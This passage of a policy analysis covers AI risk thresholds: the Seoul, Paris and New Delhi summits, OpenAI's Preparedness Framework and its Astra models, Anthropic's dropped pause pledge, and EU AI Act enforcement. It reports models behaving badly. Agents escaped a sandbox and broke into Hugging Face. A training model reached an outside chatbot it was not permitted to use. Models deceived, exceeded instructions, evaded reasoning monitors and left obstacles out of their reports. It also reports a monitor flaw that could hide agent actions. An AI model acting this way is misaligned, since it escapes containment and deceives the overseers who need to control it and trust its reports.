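The next day ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the summit but did not sign. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, but did not promise to adopt anything. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made a stronger claim, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to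 develop shared risk thresholds.

The ministers named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks. One was to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was to evade human oversight, for example when a model deceives people or copies itself without permission.

The two texts define the threshold differently. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but its filters block nearly every such request. The model would cross the ministers' threshold, which is based on how dangerous it would be without safeguards, but not the company's, which takes the safeguards into account. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, made the same distinction when she said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

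Under the companies' text, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. If the ministers had agreed on a threshold, and if an informal agreement counted, the companies would have had to take it into account.

### Who sets the threshold and who decides that a model has crossed it

A working threshold needs someone to set it, someone to measure models against it, someone to decide whether a model has crossed it, and a response if one has. The companies' text covers all four, mostly in the companies' favour, while the ministers' text covers hardly any.

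| Question | Companies' text | Ministers' text |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Each company, with input from its home government "as appropriate" | Governments together with companies, academics and civil society, with no body in charge |
| Who measures? | The company, which also considers outside tests "as appropriate" | No one in particular, though governments will promote credible external evaluations |
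| Who decides that a model has crossed it? | The company | Not stated |
| What follows? | More mitigation, or in the extreme no development or deployment | Not stated |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, took up these questions after Seoul. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024) was open to anyone for comments and drew 45 participants. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

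The experts firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments do it alone (−0.42). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

The experts agreed least about what should happen after a model exceeds a threshold, which the ministers had left out. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly that a threshold had been exceeded, but they did not agree on what else a company should do. One of the statements that divided them most was that a capability threshold should determine whether development pauses. Experts from companies were also much less supportive than the others of a requirement to notify an independent public body (0.5 against 1.33).

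Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds were the right tool, so they warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey is therefore better evidence of how experts would design a threshold than of how many want one.

### Paris, February 2025

Thresholds were discussed at a side event to the French summit. The OECD and Britain's institute held the two-hour session on a campus outside Paris on 7 February, three days before the leaders met. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office among the speakers, as well as a specialist in nuclear safety.

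The participants had precise thresholds from other industries to consider. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Some participants pointed out that such a number would be hard to estimate for AI, because AI has little history of incidents and a general-purpose model can cause harm in so many ways. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session, proposes no threshold, and its open questions include what to do when a model crosses one.

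The AI Action Summit (2025) ended with a statement from 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, which does not mention thresholds. Its only reference to the pledges made at the earlier summits is "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that an early draft had included a promise of "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on those commitments. The final text dropped both that promise and the mention of work by the network of AI safety institutes.

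Companies had promised to publish their frameworks in time for Paris, but the programme gave them no opportunity to report on them, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses the summit of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. This is accurate about the leaders' statement but a little unfair to the people at the side event, which was an official part of the programme.

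### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later, 87 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and contains no threshold or plan to develop one. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that it never refers to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

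Companies also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Perrigo (2026) observed in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the commitments did not explicitly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

None of this produced a shared government threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) states that nobody had published an authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the Seoul ministers described. Neither the New Delhi declaration in February nor the institutes' guidance in July supplied one. The United States has a classified threshold for hacking ability, and European law has its own thresholds, but these are not shared. Switzerland is due to host the next summit.

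### Which governments changed their position

The United States changed its position most openly. The Biden administration had signed the ministers' statement, but the Trump administration refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In New Delhi, White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", a day before that summit's declaration came out with American support. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. This position does not rule out a voluntary shared threshold, but the administration has shown no interest in one.

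France also moved away from its Seoul promise, under the same president, Emmanuel Macron. He wanted the French summit to convey optimism and opportunity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and the change of name from "safety" to "action" reflected this. The Seoul ministers' statement already used the name "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen its new emphasis by May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office.

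Britain's reasons are harder to interpret. Its government changed in July 2024, and the new one also declined to sign the Paris declaration. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. But Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which offers even less on both subjects, so this objection can't have been decisive for long. Britain's institute meanwhile kept working on thresholds and asked other researchers to join.

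China had not signed the ministers' statement, so it had no promise to abandon. In Paris and New Delhi it signed texts that contained no commitments on thresholds. India had signed in Seoul, but as host of the New Delhi summit it concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries.

### Premature, rigid and bad for business

Opponents of government thresholds think setting them too early would do large and immediate harm. Vance argued in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off. He also argued that restrictions would favour established companies, which can afford to comply, over newcomers. Kratsios thinks countries will adopt AI faster with less bureaucracy and less central control.

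Some participants in the OECD consultation had more technical objections. On thresholds defined by the risk of harm, one wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Others objected to thresholds defined by training compute. A threshold set too low subjects many harmless models to extra scrutiny, while one set too high covers almost no models. Developers can also design a model to stay just below the threshold. Fourteen participants thought compute thresholds would soon be out of date, in part because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less compute.

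The complaint that numbers become dated is a strong one against thresholds based on training compute, and most supporters of thresholds accept it. In the consultation, 26 participants said that compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold. A threshold for what a model can do does not become obsolete when training gets cheaper, although the tests for it may. Such a threshold also need not burden small developers much. Under the Venice scientists' plan, described in Gardels, models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing.

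On the concern that thresholds are premature, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends combining several kinds of evidence when there is no perfect method. If governments wait, the companies selling the models decide for now how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that companies were defining thresholds by capability without appearing to have clear limits on how likely or how severe a harm they would accept.

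The concern about competitiveness is harder to answer, because China was not among the governments that promised to work on a shared threshold. Chinese companies did sign the other text, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three that had signed by then had published the safety framework they promised. An American official could therefore reasonably doubt that a common threshold would slow a Chinese competitor.

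### Why governments never produced a threshold

The change of American government does not fully explain the missed deadline. When Trump took office, three weeks before the Paris summit, the Seoul signatories had already had eight months to draft proposals. Publicly, they could point only to the OECD's consultation and survey, and the survey's full results did not appear until August 2025, six months after the deadline. Officials may have had drafts that they never published. Since then, American opposition has made a revival much less likely. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier AI development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries have no leverage to force a global conversation.

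Doubts about measurement probably explain some of the delay. The surveyed experts thought that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. Experts from companies agreed with this less strongly than the others (0.67 against 1.46), so the concern was not just an industry excuse. But ministers could still have explained in words what it means to "meaningfully assist" a weapon maker. Several companies used the same imperfect science to publish thresholds, often for the same dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, hacking and models acting on their own.

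Those company frameworks look like a substitute for government action, though some who welcomed them in 2024 had expected them to lead to more of it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the companies' commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interpreted the ministers' promise as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the limits companies set for themselves. By the New Delhi summit, governments were praising voluntary measures led by industry.

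However, a government that relied on company frameworks would want to know whether they existed. In Paris, governments removed the promise to monitor them, and by November 2025 eight of the twenty companies that had signed had not published one. The frameworks probably made the shared threshold easier to drop, but they did not serve the same purpose. It seems more likely that the main governments had stopped wanting what the threshold was meant to achieve. Wanting it is the first of the four conditions for a binding linkage, and without that the quality of the company frameworks hardly matters.

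Joint testing put little pressure on them to reconsider. The ministers made their promise before the institutes' network existed, so the joint exercises cannot have caused it. The exercises did not depend on the promise either, since the institutes carried on without a threshold. The American refusal was therefore not a cut-off in this theory's sense, which would require that the joint work still needed a threshold.

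## What companies did when their models crossed a threshold

Governments never wrote the shared thresholds they had promised in Seoul, but companies wrote their own. In 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed its highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's response is the best available evidence of what happens after a model crosses a threshold, but it isn't evidence about agreements between states, because a company writes its framework alone, judges its own models against it and can amend it without anyone's consent.

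### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. In each area, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Before using the model widely internally, the company also needs safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend.

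A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then apply safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

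The halt resembles a capability limit, but it ends as soon as OpenAI writes the missing standard. According to the framework's list of changes, reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The consequence clause therefore requires mitigation, with a temporary halt if OpenAI has not yet decided what the mitigation should be.

OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that even for the High level it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The framework had no safeguard standard for the Critical level.

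By the summer of 2026, outsiders also found it hard to tell who was doing this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgment. OpenAI interpreted the uncertain evidence cautiously and acted before it was sure.

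OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, some Astra training and tests met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 1 September 2026, designated Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and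 combined them into working attacks.

The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and applied stricter rules to accounts that looked risky. It reported these results from its own tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests designed to get past its cyber safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
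| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but 8.5% of the requests still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on separate filters to catch them. The framework sets no pass mark for either test, so outsiders cannot tell from the figures whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised searches for software flaws. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained it to stay within the targets a researcher is authorised to examine.

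OpenAI's framework can be read to mean either that the company kept its promise to halt development or that it broke it. A critic could argue that OpenAI should have stopped all development on 7 August, since it had no published Critical standard and could not show that Astra was below the threshold. The framework applies extra safeguards even to models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only to models that are Critical, and that it had set out the safeguards such a model needs by the time it designated Astra. The designation and the approval of the safeguards came in the same announcement, so OpenAI never publicly described the model as Critical and its protections as inadequate at the same time.

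In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it briefed reporters on 18 August, after the warning about Astra.

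### Two incidents and two pauses

OpenAI also slowed down that summer because of an incident that did not involve Astra. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

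OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It linked the pause to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, it described the pause more simply, as a way to strengthen its training systems after the break-in. The break-in was probably the main cause, though the threshold added to the pressure. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safety measures were not just a reaction to Hugging Face.

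OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, while it raised the security requirements and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covered. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that computing for something else.

The second pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot, which its task did not permit. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that OpenAI expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI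 then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links this pause to a different set of events, in which agents examined government websites in unexpected ways. But Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* and OpenAI's own account attribute it to the contact with the chatbot. Either way, OpenAI paused because of something the agents did, and no model had crossed a new capability threshold.

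OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. Before resuming, it had used teams of its own agents to attack the training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

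### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled only one release in these months, and for a different reason. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). She said it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

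A capability threshold would not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI had released a Critical model weeks earlier, so strong hacking ability alone did not prevent a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of how the model tended to behave. If two governments had agreed only on a threshold for hacking ability, they would have given the same treatment to the released model and a more deceptive one with equal ability.

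Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. His concern is illustrated by OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rates the model Critical in cybersecurity. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High in AI self-improvement, which covers AI speeding up AI research.

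By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was better at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work to users. The company compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so the figures do not show whether it improved on GPT-6.1. No outside body had a say in OpenAI's decision that GPT-6.1's faults were unacceptable and GPT-6.2 Astra's were acceptable.

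OpenAI now uses evidence about its models' behaviour more formally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also requires more evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. These rules could catch a model like GPT-6.1 earlier, but OpenAI still applies them itself.

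### Triggers and responses compared

The table lists the cases where OpenAI gave a reason. The framework has only a general rule for incidents, which is to review the safeguards if they are not working as expected.

| Trigger | Required response | Actual response | Was capability limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident: agents broke into Hugging Face (July) | Review the safeguards | Two-week pause in some training; largest run held until 28 August | No, but delayed |
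| Possible threshold crossing: Astra might be Critical (7 August) | Extra safeguards during development | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | No, but delayed |
| Threshold crossing: Astra designated Critical (1 September) | Halt until a Critical standard exists; adequate safeguards during development and at release | Declared the safeguards sufficient; released the model with its strongest hacking functions restricted | No, access was limited |
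| Incident: a model in training reached an outside chatbot (20 September) | Review the safeguards | 11-day pause; training resumed offline | No, but delayed |
| Failed alignment tests: GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No release without adequate safeguards | Cancelled the release | For this model only |
| Threshold crossings: GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in self-improvement (November) | Adequate safeguards and stronger security | Released the model with added safeguards | No |

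OpenAI did not adopt a ceiling on what its next model could do in any of these cases. When a model crossed a threshold, OpenAI added protections, and it cancelled a release only because of how the model behaved. These cases are a small sample from one company, which chose the tests and when to publish them. OpenAI may also have held back other models without announcing it.

Joint testing by governments did not trigger any of these responses either. OpenAI's concerns about Astra came from its own tests, and it then promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further testing. American officials more directly influenced the staggered release of GPT-5.6, which Fortune (2026) attributes to their own judgment of the model's abilities. The staggered release also limited access to the model rather than its capabilities.

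### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic once made a broader promise than OpenAI's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

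The argument for this change is that if a company pauses while an equally advanced rival continues, the world still gets the dangerous model, perhaps from a less careful developer, and the company that paused loses influence over how the industry develops. In June 2026, Anthropic still argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. Scientific American observed that this would require rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, without a treaty obliging them to.

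The case against the change is that it removes the promise in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead and companies are most tempted to neglect safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. And because it withdrew the earlier pledge on its own, outsiders have less reason to rely on its replacement.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he believed it and OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He objected to the race as a whole rather than to the wording of a policy, but a pause that depends on having a lead does not address his objection.

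After dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. The delay shows that a company may hold back without a binding promise, but it is weak evidence about thresholds because Anthropic did not attribute the delay to one.

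### When rivals do not follow the same rules

OpenAI's framework also allows for rivals, but in a different way. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. Then it must meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
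2. It acknowledges the change publicly.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI did not invoke this clause in any of its announcements about Astra. It strengthened its safeguards that summer, at some commercial cost. The clause is still a useful model for an agreement among several parties, because it shows what they would have to settle before one of them could relax its safeguards.

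If several companies adopted OpenAI's clause, one company outside the arrangement could still lower the standard for all of them. Suppose four companies adopt it, and their safeguards each stop 95 of 100 dangerous requests. None of them can relax first, because each needs a rival whose safeguards are already weaker. Then a fifth company, which has promised nothing, releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60. The other four could go down to 61 and still be more protective than the fifth. The clause's condition on overall risk might stop them sooner, but each company would judge that for itself. The clause also doesn't require them to restore their old safeguards if the fifth company later improves.

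Anthropic's condition can fail to produce a pause even without an outsider. Suppose the same four companies are about equally advanced, and each has promised to pause only if it has a significant lead. None of them has one, so none has to pause, even if all four would gladly stop together. OpenAI's clause requires a company to keep its safeguards until it can show that a rival has weaker ones, while Anthropic's condition lets a company that is not ahead continue from the start. OpenAI's default is therefore much safer for a limit among several parties.

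Governments that copied OpenAI's clause would need a way to confirm what a rival had done. Joint testing could help, since the British and American institutes have already measured a Chinese model's hacking ability together. But a reliable test could also weaken the agreement. If it showed that an outsider had released a Critical model with poor safeguards, every member would have the evidence it needed to relax its own limits. Members would stay bound if nobody could confirm this, because the clause requires rigorous confirmation.

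This is a practical problem because followers trail leaders by an estimated 4 to 7 months, according to AISI. An open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, could reach the Critical level in the first half of 2027 if that lag held after Astra. A clause like OpenAI's could then take effect within a year of the first crossing, unless the agreement also covered the followers.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it had paused training, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI now wants common standards. This is close to the evidence that a functional linkage requires, because a company is saying that it cannot easily sustain its safeguards alone. But the pressure for common standards comes from competition and from incidents in OpenAI's own systems. Governments could also relieve that pressure by requiring every developer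 to monitor its models and restrict dangerous functions, without agreeing on how capable a model may become.

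## Thresholds, access and penalties in European Union law

The European Union already requires developers to monitor their most advanced models and reduce the risks. The rules are part of the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, which applies to any company that puts a model on the market in the EU's 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. No other case since 2024 has combined a threshold, access for testers and penalties in binding law.

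### What 10^25 operations of training trigger

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models of the day, or models with an equivalent impact. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers.

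A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each weight in the model and each token of training text. A hypothetical model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would then need:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is just over the threshold. A model half the size, trained on the same amount of text, would fall under it, even if better data made the smaller model more dangerous. The threshold measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do, so it is not a capability threshold. It is also not a capability limit, because a company may exceed it if it accepts extra duties.

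The law allows for the presumption to be wrong in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code urged the Commission to consider such a change, but the threshold was still the same a year later. The experts had written the code for 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years.

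The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists the extra duties. The company must test the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to decide. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are not, so a company that declines must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out this procedure:

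1. The company identifies the risks. Four are always on the list, according to *The EU Code of Practice*: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these four, it defines measurable tiers of ability and describes the safeguards that each tier will require.
3. It tests the model and estimates the risk, with a safety margin in case the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or the safeguards fail.
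4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, and proceeds only if it is.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, the company withholds, restricts, withdraws or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and repeats the assessment.

The tiers are capability thresholds, and the last step is the consequence clause. The company writes the tiers and decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it must do so in advance, which prevents it from relaxing its standards just before a release. This protection is limited because the company may revise its framework, but it must explain each revision and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

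The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's highest tier for hacking is Critical, and GPT-6 Astra has reached it. If OpenAI uses the same tiers for its European duties, it needs to add a higher one. A company can therefore comply by adding tiers as its models improve, and the code sets no tier that a model must not reach.

### Does development ever have to stop?

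A signatory promises to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if the risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this requires a company to stop work on an unfinished model that is too dangerous. But the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it can resume work once it has added enough safeguards.

The Commission's own powers do not clearly extend to model development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research or development. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to adopt mitigations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the article does not empower it to order an end to training. A company that lost access to the European market could keep developing the model and sell it elsewhere.

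| Line | Who sets it | What follows when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations of training | EU lawmakers; the Commission can amend it | Extra duties |
| Tier of ability | The company | The safeguards the company described for that tier |
| Unacceptable risk | The company; the Commission can investigate and intervene | No release, or restriction, withdrawal or recall, until the risk is acceptable |

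EU law therefore sets no fixed level of capability that AI models may not exceed. It can still keep an individual model off the market if no safeguard makes the risk acceptable. The companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but an outside body enforces the EU version.

### Access, recalls and fines

British and American testers get unreleased models because companies agree to provide them. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access if a company's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, according to its *Article 92*. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) later added detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off its logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

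These powers do not amount to a routine test before release. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore read the company's complete evidence only after people have begun to use the model.

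In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is closer to a veto than any power British or American testers have. But the Commission needs an apparent breach of the Act as well as a risk of serious damage, so a high score on a hacking test would not be enough.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum is the same whether a company breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a request to recall a model. A company that expected to earn much more than the fine from a model might prefer to pay, though it would also risk further action.

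### Signatories and the first binding requests

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In the summer of 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show in some other way that it met the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign.

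The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, it held technical talks with developers. It says it still prefers such talks and would use its formal powers where they are not enough.

The Commission used those powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers in these proceedings, so his date is probably right. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is misleading because companies may ignore a simple request about some other AI systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 91* requires the company to answer,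 and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. In the first, it asked developers about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

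By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 says the replies were about safety and security, although Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that many concerned copyright and training data. Either way, EU law obliged Chinese developers to answer, even though China has no agreement with the EU on AI thresholds. The EU could require this because it controls access to a large market, whereas the Seoul ministers' statement could not because China never signed it.

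The Commission also issued a public warning on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have recalled a model or fined a developer by early December.

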